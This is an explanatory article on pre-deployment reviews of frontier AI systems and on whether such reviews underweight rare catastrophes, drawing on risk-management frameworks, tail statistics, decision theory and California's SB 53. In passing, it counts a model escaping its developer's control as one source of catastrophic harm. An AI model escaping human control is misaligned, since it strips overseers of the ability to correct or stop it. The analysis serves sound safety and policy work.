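# Pre-deployment reviews of AI systems and the risk of rare catastrophes

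## What a pre-deployment review asks

A pre-deployment review is an examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, by its developer or by outsiders, that informs the decision whether and how to put it into use. Most of the debate about these reviews concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT. A reviewer may test what the model can do (for example, whether it could help a novice make a known pathogen, or could break into a well-defended network), try to get past the filters and monitors around it, and read the developer's own analysis of what might go wrong. The reviewer usually makes a recommendation, and someone else makes the decision.

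People can start using an AI model well before its public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes three stages: research inside sealed-off computer environments, practical work by its own employees, and release to outsiders. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

Critics say reviewers focus mostly on whether safeguards are in place, and too little on how likely a catastrophe still is with those safeguards. If the critics are right, a very unlikely but very large harm can have little effect on the decision.

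### Who carries one out

AI companies do much of the reviewing themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the process may change. At Amazon, senior leaders approve the safeguards for a dangerous capability and read a report on how well they worked before a "go/no-go decision". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes that policy, scored Amazon 10 percent on whether it has people whose role is to advise and challenge management about risk.

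Outside assessors work under contract with the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites research on early audits with weaker protections, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication. Control over scope may matter most for rare catastrophes, because a company that defines the scope can direct even excellent assessors to the wrong question.

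Governments also test models, and the American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Developers work with the government voluntarily. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that an executive order of June 2026 told agencies to devise a scheme under which a company can give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and that the White House finalised the scheme in August without publishing it. An Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and says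 the centre has no permanent head and has stopped making its safety reports public.

A regulator, unlike a tester, can hold a model back. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill in November 2026 that would give the National Security Agency a similar role. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. Even under this bill, release would depend on the measures a developer takes rather than on the level of risk.

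### The steps of risk management

Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have a routine for this kind of problem, and most proposals for AI borrow it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists five steps that most industries share, taken from an older review of the field. Ziosi and colleagues follow the international standard ISO 31000 and divide the work slightly differently, but the routine is much the same.

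Before any testing, the reviewers decide which systems, uses and harms they will consider, and how much risk would be acceptable. One reason to write the limit down early is that people who already have the results and a launch date can talk themselves into a limit that lets the launch go ahead.

Next they look for hazards, meaning sources of potential harm, and write down the path from each hazard to an injury, because they won't later estimate the risk of any path they miss. For example, a malicious user might use advice from a model with extensive knowledge of biology to acquire and grow a pathogen, causing an outbreak. Campos and colleagues want developers to go beyond published lists of risks and add open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack the system without a fixed set of harms to look for.

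In the analysis, reviewers estimate how likely the harm from each path is and how bad it would be. Safety standards define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, which reviewers may express in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "critical". The risk before any safeguards is called the inherent risk. Developers of frontier models tend to use a capability threshold instead, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold mainly indicates whether a harm is possible.

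Reviewers then examine the safeguards (also called mitigations), which lower either the chance of the harm or its severity. Safety engineers rank inherently safe design first, because a hazard that the designer has removed cannot come back when a guard fails. Protective devices rank second and warnings to the user last. For a language model, removing dangerous material from the training data resembles safe design, while a filter that blocks dangerous answers is more like a protective device, such as the guard on a saw.

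The residual risk is the risk that remains after these steps. The reviewers compare it with the limit set at the planning stage and, if it is too high, send the system back for more safeguards and another assessment. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, the developer should not release the system, or should recall it if it is already on the market. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. It describes a "risk owner" who must either accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

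So the routine calls for two estimates of the same danger, one before the safeguards and one after. The second is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives a simple example about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some requests will still get through, so it adds deliberative alignment, a further technique meant to catch them. The risk owner may then accept a risk, but the risk in the example is that human feedback has made the model more sycophantic, which is a side effect of a safeguard. Although the passage is about handling residual risk, the final decision leaves out the chance that somebody still gets help with a weapon. The example is only a sketch, but it shows how easily a list of safeguards can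 replace an estimate of the remaining danger.

### Two questions that can settle a review

Once the safeguards are built and tested, reviewers in a *mitigation-focused* review judge whether the safeguards are adequate. In an *outcome-focused* review, they judge how likely a catastrophe still is and whether that likelihood is acceptable. Outcome-focused reviewers still have to test the safeguards, because they can't estimate the remaining risk without knowing how well the safeguards work. The two kinds of review may therefore involve identical experiments and differ only in how reviewers use the results.

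The mitigation question has the practical advantage that a team can attack a filter a thousand times and count how often it fails, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate their frequency.

Real reviews mix the two questions, sometimes within a sentence. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says its advisory group reviews whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize severe risk", which sounds like the mitigation question. Yet in the framework itself, OpenAI commits to evaluating how likely severe harms are to occur in deployment with its safeguards in place, which is the outcome question. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, goes further towards outcomes. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control over a model, and promises not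 to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, it weighs that risk "in light of the sufficiency of implemented safeguards" and does not specify what probability would be too high. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the newest of these documents, OpenAI's test is whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

Whether the mitigation question differs from the outcome question depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means that the safeguards bring the chance of disaster below some limit, the two questions are the same. If it means that the safeguards are the ones on the list, or that they are as good as the industry's best, the questions differ, and the answer to the mitigation question can be yes while the danger is still large.

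Campos and colleagues relate three quantities: a developer's risk tolerance, meaning the level of risk it commits not to exceed, how dangerous the model is, and how well the safeguards work. Any two of these determine the third, so the tolerance and the danger together set a minimum strength for the safeguards. Without a stated tolerance, that minimum can't be calculated, and a verdict of "adequate" rests on somebody's unstated sense of how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues charge that in early 2025 developers were defining their tolerance only implicitly, through the safeguards they happened to choose.

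### Systems A and B

In an invented example, systems A and B have the same safeguards, which remove 90 percent of the risk in each. The catastrophe to worry about in both is an event that kills 10,000 people. The systems differ in how likely that event is without the safeguards.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance before safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths a year before safeguards | 1 | 100 |
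| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | 90% | 90% |
| Yearly chance after safeguards | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year after safeguards | 0.1 | 10 |

Expected deaths are the chance of the event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. System B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people in a given year, so its expected deaths are ten per year, although the actual number is zero in almost every year.

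A reviewer who scores only the safeguards would use the third row and rate the systems alike, even though B is a hundred times worse in the last row. Measuring the safeguards by how many lives they save would not help, because B's avert 90 expected deaths a year and A's avert only 0.9, so B would score higher.

Suppose *p* is the yearly chance before safeguards, *e* is the share of it that the safeguards remove, and *t* is the highest yearly chance that anyone is prepared to accept. The residual chance is *p* × (1 − *e*), which stays within the limit only if *e* is at least 1 − *t*/*p*. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, System A needs safeguards that remove 90 percent of the risk, and it has them. System B needs safeguards that remove 99.9 percent, and with System A's safeguards its residual chance would be 100 times the limit.

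Capability thresholds require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, so a developer could fairly object that no competent company would give both systems the same safeguards. Where thresholds work, they cover in advance part of what the outcome reviewer would assess. But they sort models into only a few broad tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses three for cyber offence and three for CBRN, and two models in the same tier could still differ greatly in risk. A and B could also differ in risk for reasons other than ability. If one of two equally capable models reached far more people with an interest in building a weapon, its inherent risk would be higher even though both performed the same on every capability test.

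The mistake would take a long time to discover after release. System A has a 99.99 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and System B has a 99 percent chance, so anyone comparing their records after ten years would almost certainly find no catastrophe in either.

### The charge, premise by premise

To say that reviews *underweight* rare catastrophes is to say that these harms have less influence on the decision than some stated standard would give them. Expected harm, the standard in the table above, is the usual one. The charge then needs four premises:

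1. Reviews centre on mitigations.
2. Reviews of that kind do not bound the residual risk.
3. Rare catastrophes are a large part of the total harm to expect.
4. Nothing else in the process makes up for the omission.

All four have to hold, at least roughly. They are quite different sorts of claim, and someone can accept one and doubt the next.

OpenAI's documents suggest that "reviews centre on mitigations" is too simple a description of what companies say they do. The claim is about practice, though, and these documents don't settle what reviewers actually examined for each model. Campos and colleagues made their complaint in February 2025, before OpenAI described estimating the probability of severe harms in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Their narrower point, that developers do not publish an explicit tolerance, still fits that document.

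The premise about bounding is partly a matter of logic. Systems A and B show that a good score for safeguards is compatible with very different levels of remaining risk, so a reviewer cannot set an upper limit from the score alone. A reviewer who also has even a crude estimate of the inherent risk can set one. For example, if there are good grounds for thinking that the inherent yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000, safeguards that remove 90 percent of it leave at most 1 in 100,000. The premise therefore fails wherever a sound estimate of the inherent risk informed the choice of safeguards.

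How much of a system's total harm comes from rare catastrophes depends on how much harm it does otherwise. If System B's everyday failures killed one person a year, the catastrophe would account for ten of the eleven expected deaths. If they killed a thousand, it would account for about 1 percent, and a review that ignored it would miss little by this standard. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2021 concept paper in which NIST called for attention to the aggregate risk from improbable, high-consequence effects of AI, and argues that assessments should explicitly cover catastrophic risk. This is a reason to look for such risks, but it does not establish how much of the total harm they account for.

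The last premise is the easiest to overlook, because a review is one part of a longer process and other parts may cover its gaps. A company might set its capability thresholds cautiously enough that even a system like B gets the safeguards it needs. OpenAI, for example, reports having treated models as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Outside assessors might ask questions the company did not, and a regulator might impose its own limit. Monitoring after release might catch failed attempts and near misses long before a catastrophe, which would give System B an informative track record. Each of these measures could make up for a narrow review, provided that the people responsible for that measure are looking for the rare case and have the power to act on what they find.

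## How much weight rare catastrophes should get

Expected harm is the usual standard for weighting rare catastrophes, but some people think it gives large disasters too little weight, and others think it gives the least likely ones far too much. The choice of standard matters most for these events, since every sensible standard gives about the same answer for small, common harms.

### Expected harm and its rivals

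A reviewer who uses expected harm considers a product that is certain to kill 1,000 people, one at a time, as bad as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million at once. The argument for this is that a society faces thousands of separate risks, and if it spends its safety budget wherever the money prevents the most expected deaths, it will very probably lose fewer people over the years than it would under another rule. The argument gets weaker as the events get bigger, because there are fewer of them to average over, and later good luck can't make up for a disaster that nobody survives.

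Many people would say that the million deaths at once are worse. A large enough disaster destroys the means of recovering from it. For example, an epidemic that fills every hospital also kills people who happen to have heart attacks that month. Suppose the badness of an event that kills *n* people is *n*^1.1 instead of *n*. The 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths then counts about four times as heavily as the 1,000 separate deaths. With *n*^1.3 it counts 63 times as heavily. Nobody can observe which exponent is right, so a critic who relies on this standard has to defend a value judgement as well as a factual claim.

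Insurers have a more practical reason for the same aversion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that an insurer has to hold much more capital against losses that vary a lot than against steady losses with the same average, so it must charge more for cover.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when regulators know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. He took the idea from the theory of financial options.

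Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can take the weights back once people have copied them. Publication is worth 20 in some unit, but there is a 1-in-10 chance that the model makes possible a harm of 150, so publishing now has an expected value of 20 − 15 = 5. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers for a year, the benefit of eventual publication drops to 17, but by the end of the year the developer knows whether the harm is real. It publishes only if the model is safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 17 = 15.3. Waiting is much better, provided the developer really does learn something during the year. The calculation uses only expected value, so at least part of the special caution about irreversible harm comes from taking later decisions into account and doesn't require any extra aversion to such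 harm.

All of this assumes that reviewers can put some probability on the harm. Economists call a danger with known probabilities a risk, and use "uncertainty" (or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight) when nobody can assign the probabilities. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay precautions that cost money now but whose benefits come in the distant future, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two reasons don't require a new standard, because they describe failures to give expected harm its full weight. Only the distinction between risk and uncertainty takes the principle beyond expected harm.

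The strict form of precaution under uncertainty is the maximin rule, which Sunstein states as "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome". In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) reports that Sunstein considers the rule a poor guide to public policy in general and reserves it for cases where probabilities are unavailable. The restriction makes sense because a regulator following maximin would give up any amount of ordinary benefit to make the worst case slightly less bad, however unlikely that case was.

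Maximin also gives less guidance than it seems to, because withholding a model can have a terrible worst case too, such as an epidemic the model would have helped to stop. Kolt similarly criticizes stronger versions of the precautionary principle for ignoring what is lost by not using a technology. Complete ignorance is also rare. If a reviewer can place the yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, maximin ignores that information, but the range is still too wide to support a single expected-harm figure.

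Aversion to large losses gives rare catastrophes more weight than expected harm does, and precaution usually does too. So if a review gives them less weight than expected harm would, people who hold the more cautious standards will also object. They may still object if the review gives catastrophes the weight that expected harm requires. Expected harm is therefore the hardest of these standards for critics to base their charge on, but the most persuasive if they succeed.

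### When a few events carry most of the harm

A reviewer who ignores rare, enormous events might miss almost none of the expected harm or most of it, depending on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The Pareto distribution, which statisticians use for quantities such as personal fortunes and large insurance claims, makes the missed share easy to calculate.

If harmful events follow a Pareto distribution with minimum size *m*, the chance that an event is at least *k* times that size is *k*^(−*a*). The exponent *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases, and a low exponent means a heavy tail. When *a* is above 1, the average event size is finite and equals *am*/(*a* − 1). Integrating size times probability density from *km* upwards gives the large events' contribution to this average, *amk*^(1−*a*)/(*a* − 1). Dividing that contribution by the average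 gives *k*^(1−*a*), the share of the expected loss that comes from events at least *k* times the minimum size.

For events at least 1,000 times the minimum size, the results are as follows.

| Exponent *a* | How many events are this large | Share of expected loss they carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 in 1,400 | 71% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
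| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.0001% |

With an exponent of 1.2, the largest 0.025 percent of events, roughly, account for a quarter of the expected loss. With an exponent of 3, events that large account for only a millionth of it, and a reviewer could ignore them. The two exponents are not far apart, and it can be hard to tell in practice which is right, because the data that would settle it are the large events themselves. If the true exponent is 1.2, a record of 1,000 past incidents has a 78 percent chance of containing none of these events. Someone who averaged the losses in the record would probably underestimate the expected loss and see nothing wrong with the result.

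An exponent of 1 or below implies an infinite expected loss, but real losses are limited by the number of people and the amount of property that exist. Adding a ceiling to the distribution reduces the share of expected loss that comes from the largest events, but often not by much. If the exponent is 1.2 and no event can exceed a million times the minimum, events above 1,000 times the minimum still account for 20 percent of the expected loss.

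### Which case fits AI

Nobody has measured an exponent for harms from AI. The closest evidence comes from Trout and colleagues, a large group from insurers, universities and AI companies. The lead author works for a firm that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They report that a composite index of incidents with frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions, and that the index combines very different kinds of incident.

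They also think the worst losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

This is weaker evidence of a thickening tail than it seems. The largest of 2,000 incidents will usually be larger than the largest of 1,000, even if the technology hasn't changed. With a Pareto exponent of 1.2, doubling the number of incidents every year would by itself raise the typical yearly record by 78 percent a year. To show that the tail is thickening, one would need evidence that large losses are becoming a bigger fraction of all losses, which a handful of lawsuits can't provide.

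The better argument in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is that losses could arise together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model could hit thousands of businesses, and many small failures would add up to one very large loss. Even so, Trout and colleagues claim only that AI losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the extremes.

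In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) uses a toy model to show how losses from AI could have a heavy tail. The AI system in the model has one control parameter, which might represent its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one, where the loss grows as a power of the distance past the critical value. Perrier derives a Pareto-like tail for the losses, but only if the control parameter has a suitably heavy tail, meaning that its extreme values don't become rare too quickly. The model therefore mostly replaces a question about the size of losses with one about the behaviour of the parameter, and Perrier also notes a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk".

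Even a well-measured exponent for chatbot mistakes wouldn't help much in estimating the risk of engineered pandemics. Refund disputes and pandemics have different causes, and there's no reason to expect one curve to fit both. Trout and colleagues also treat them separately, and expect private insurers to cover virtually none of the losses above $50 billion. For now, the claim that rare catastrophes make up much of the expected harm from AI is based on arguments about how they might happen, some of them good, rather than on loss statistics.

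### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have had a similar debate about missing data. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) argued that ignorance about how a system works can itself make the tail heavy. He called his most striking result the dismal theorem.

A fall in living standards can be measured by *x*, where people end up consuming e^(−*x*) times what they consume today. At *x* = 0 nothing has changed, and at *x* = 2.3 they have lost nine-tenths. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to someone poor, and a common formula makes it worth e^(*ηx*) times what it is worth today, where *η* measures how strongly people dislike losses. With *η* = 2, someone who has lost nine-tenths of their consumption values an extra dollar about 100 times as much as before. The amount society should pay today for a guaranteed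 dollar in that future is e^(*ηx*) multiplied by the probability density of *x* and integrated over every possible *x*.

If *x* follows a bell curve with a known spread *σ*, the sum is finite, because the curve's tail shrinks like e^(−*x*²/2*σ*²), which is faster than e^(*ηx*) grows. But if people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, they should average over all the spreads consistent with the data, including some very wide ones. In a standard case the result is Student's *t* distribution, whose tail shrinks only like a power of *x*. The exponential e^(*ηx*) eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number it still shrinks like a power of *x*, and the sum stays infinite. Under these assumptions society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable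 answer.

The theorem was partly a reply to economists who thought the policy question depended on discounting, which means counting future harms for less than present ones. The conclusion of the published version (2009) is that fat-tailed uncertainty can easily outweigh the effects of discounting.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose their probability distributions, but says that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and fails in a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) says these conditions concern the structure of uncertainty and aversion to risk. The calculation above gives an infinite result only if the tail is fat and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

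The sum is finite if no disaster could push consumption below some fraction of today's level. With *η* = 2, a floor of 1 percent limits the value of an extra dollar to 10,000 times what it is worth today, and a floor of 0.1 percent raises that limit to a million times. The answer may therefore depend heavily on where the analyst puts the floor, and nobody has data about that. Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from special assumptions, but Weitzman seems right that the extremes can still dominate the answer. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular mathematics.

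The point on which the two men agree is the part of their dispute that applies to AI reviews. A reviewer who assumes a thin-tailed distribution for convenience has decided, before looking at any evidence about the system, that catastrophes will hardly matter.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

If a harm's weight is its probability times its size, a large enough harm can get great weight however improbable it is. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises in return to save a vast number of lives by magic. The man puts the chance of this at one in a trillion trillion. The stranger raises the number of lives until the expected benefit exceeds the value of the wallet, so if the man goes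 by probability times size, he should hand it over.

Someone can always describe how an AI product might end humanity. If that description alone were enough to block a release, reviewers would have to block every AI product, including those that would save lives.

The objection that far-fetched scenarios would take over the decision loses much of its force if reviewers count only people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which would matter a little but not dictate the decision. The objection is strongest against reviewers who count future generations in full. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, the same chance amounts to an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and far-fetched scenarios can take over the decision.

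Philosophers have proposed several solutions. One is to limit how bad any outcome can count as being, which stops the mugger because he can't raise the stakes beyond a certain point. But near the limit, further deaths would hardly matter, which is an odd view for anyone worried about catastrophes to hold.

A simpler approach is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly his estimate of the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men don't worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. These numbers differ enormously, and the result of using any cut-off depends on how people divide up the risk. If a hundred releases each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined chance is about 1 in 1,000. That is above Buffon's cut-off,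 but a reviewer who applied it to each release separately would ignore the risk.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the mugger's promise should start with a very low probability, because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. The larger the number, the lower the probability should be. This argument works well against a stranger in the street, but less well for a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users, since that company clearly does have unusual influence over other people.

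Others argue that fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid. Suppose someone can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a 99 percent chance of saving a million. Most people would take the gamble. Suppose they are then offered a series of further trades, each of which multiplies the number of lives by a thousand and cuts the chance of success by 1 percent of its current value. After 1,000 trades the chance has fallen to about 1 in 23,000, and with enough trades it can be made as small as anyone likes. Accepting every trade leads to fanaticism, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to explain why, at some step, a thousandfold gain is no longer worth a 1 percent cut.

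Philosophers haven't agreed on how much weight rare catastrophes should get, but AI reviewers can often make decisions without settling the question. The hypothetical System B still had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe after safeguards, and people buy insurance against events about that likely. The hard cases are those where nobody can say whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. A reasonable reviewer would then want some evidence that each step towards the disaster could happen. Someone giving a serious warning about a pathogen can provide that evidence, unlike the mugger in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. Refusing a release also carries remote chances of disaster, so where there is no evidence on either side, it makes little sense to count only the speculative harms of going ahead.

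### The charge that AI regulation neglects the tail

Kolt makes the best-developed case that AI rules overlook extreme harms. He calls them "algorithmic black swans", after the writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) made the complaint slightly earlier. It asked NIST to make such risks central to its voluntary framework, and gave autonomous weapons and failures in energy or transport systems as examples.

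Kolt finds three gaps in American and European proposals. They deal poorly with general-purpose systems, whose failures can spread to everything other companies build on them. They do little about misuse as the technology becomes widely available. They also largely ignore damage to social and political institutions. He traces much of this to product-safety law, which protects individual consumers. Canada's draft act, for example, defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss, which does not include damage to an election.

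He argues that the neglect arises partly because AI companies compete to release more capable systems and don't pay for harms that spread across society, so they have little reason to invest in preventing them. He cites a count that found only about 2 percent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. Lawmakers, he adds, tend to overlook rare disasters, as other people do, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss anything that seems improbable or is hard to quantify.

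Kolt shows that the text of the rules omitted these harms, which doesn't quite show that the rules underweighted them. He doesn't estimate how likely the harms are, so he leaves open how much the rules neglected them by the standard of expected harm. His case fits the precautionary standard better. He argues that many of the largest risks are "unknown unknowns" that nobody can quantify, and that regulators should therefore give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. He doesn't say how much more, so a regulator can't tell from his argument how much is enough.

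Some of his examples aren't rare events. If biased text generators made politics more polarised, the harm would be gradual and widespread, and ordinary monitoring might pick it up. His description of the law is also dated. The European Union's 2024 AI Act includes duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which narrows the first gap and part of the others.

### How people judge rare events

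People worry too much about rare disasters in some experiments and too little in others, and much depends on how they learn about the risk. A review that ignored rare disasters might be a useful correction if people generally worried too much about them, but the evidence doesn't show that they do.

When experimenters state a small probability outright, people tend to give it too much weight. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss was the same either way, but 83 percent preferred the certain loss. When the same amounts were gains, 72 percent preferred the gamble. Most acted as if the chance were larger than 1 in 1,000, which would help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

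*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same pattern with an insurance premium of 15 to cover a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 10, but the theory predicts that most people will pay the premium. The weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 implies that the typical person treats a 1 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 4 percent.

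The result changes when people have to learn the odds for themselves. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave a hundred students a set of simple gambles. Half read the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, clicked each as often as they liked to see its outcomes, and then made one choice that counted. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 1-in-10 chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who learned by clicking.

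Small samples can explain much of this without any special psychology. The typical student clicked about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who samples a 1-in-10 event seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing it. A person who never sees it may reasonably conclude that the button is safe. Lee and colleagues formally define a black swan in a way that covers a more extreme version of this mistake, in which people treat an event with a small but real probability as impossible. They argue that such surprises can happen even in a world that isn't changing, though they offer a mathematical model rather than an experiment on people.

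Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer rose only from $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock to $10 for a 99 percent chance. For a $20 fine, which is much less frightening, the median rose from $1 to $18.

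These were students making small or hypothetical choices on their own, and a professional team with written procedures may do better. But people involved in AI reviews learn about risk in all of these ways. An engineer who has seen many releases without a catastrophe is in much the same position as the students with the buttons, and is likely to give the danger too little weight. An official who has just read a detailed scenario about an engineered plague may give it too much. That official might also give a developer almost no credit for cutting the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, because the plague is just as frightening at either probability.

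## Which systems, harms and stages are reviewed

Reviewers can underweight a catastrophe because the rules of the review leave it out. Nobody estimates or tests for a harm outside the scope, so the decision is the same as if the harm had a probability of zero. This is harder to correct than a low estimate, which somebody may raise in light of new evidence, because nobody gathers evidence about a harm that isn't under review.

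Suppose the expected number of deaths from a model is ten a year: two from cyberattacks, six from biological weapons and two from the model escaping its developer's control. A reviewer who covers only cyberattacks could halve the risk from them and report a success, but nine expected deaths a year would remain. Exclusions also compound. If the rules about systems, harms and stages of use each include 80 percent of the danger, independently of one another, the review covers only about 51 percent of it.

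California and the federal government have made very different choices about which systems, harms and stages to review. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The federal government's voluntary testing scheme is based on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

### Compute, revenue and capability

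SB 53 applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text, so a model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion fragments would be roughly at the threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training starts.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that compute is easy to measure but calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can plan their training to stay under the limit, better algorithms get the same ability from less computation, and a little extra training can change what a model can do. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by an equally dangerous one that takes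 less than 10^26 and so falls outside SB 53. The law counts later training towards the total, which stops a developer from splitting one big run into two, but a modification that takes little computation hardly changes the total.

A compute limit also misses small specialised models, such as the biological design tools discussed in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). These tools help scientists design biological molecules, but people could also misuse them to cause harm. Many of their developers work outside companies. SB 53 would leave out even a very large biological design tool, because the law covers only models with broad training data and a general purpose.

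The law's duties also depend on revenue. Only a developer that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety plan and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company with revenue of $400 million and an equally powerful model must publish its web address, the languages the model supports, the model's intended uses and other basic facts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law currently covers about five to eight companies. The California Legislature acknowledged in the text that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might need another law.

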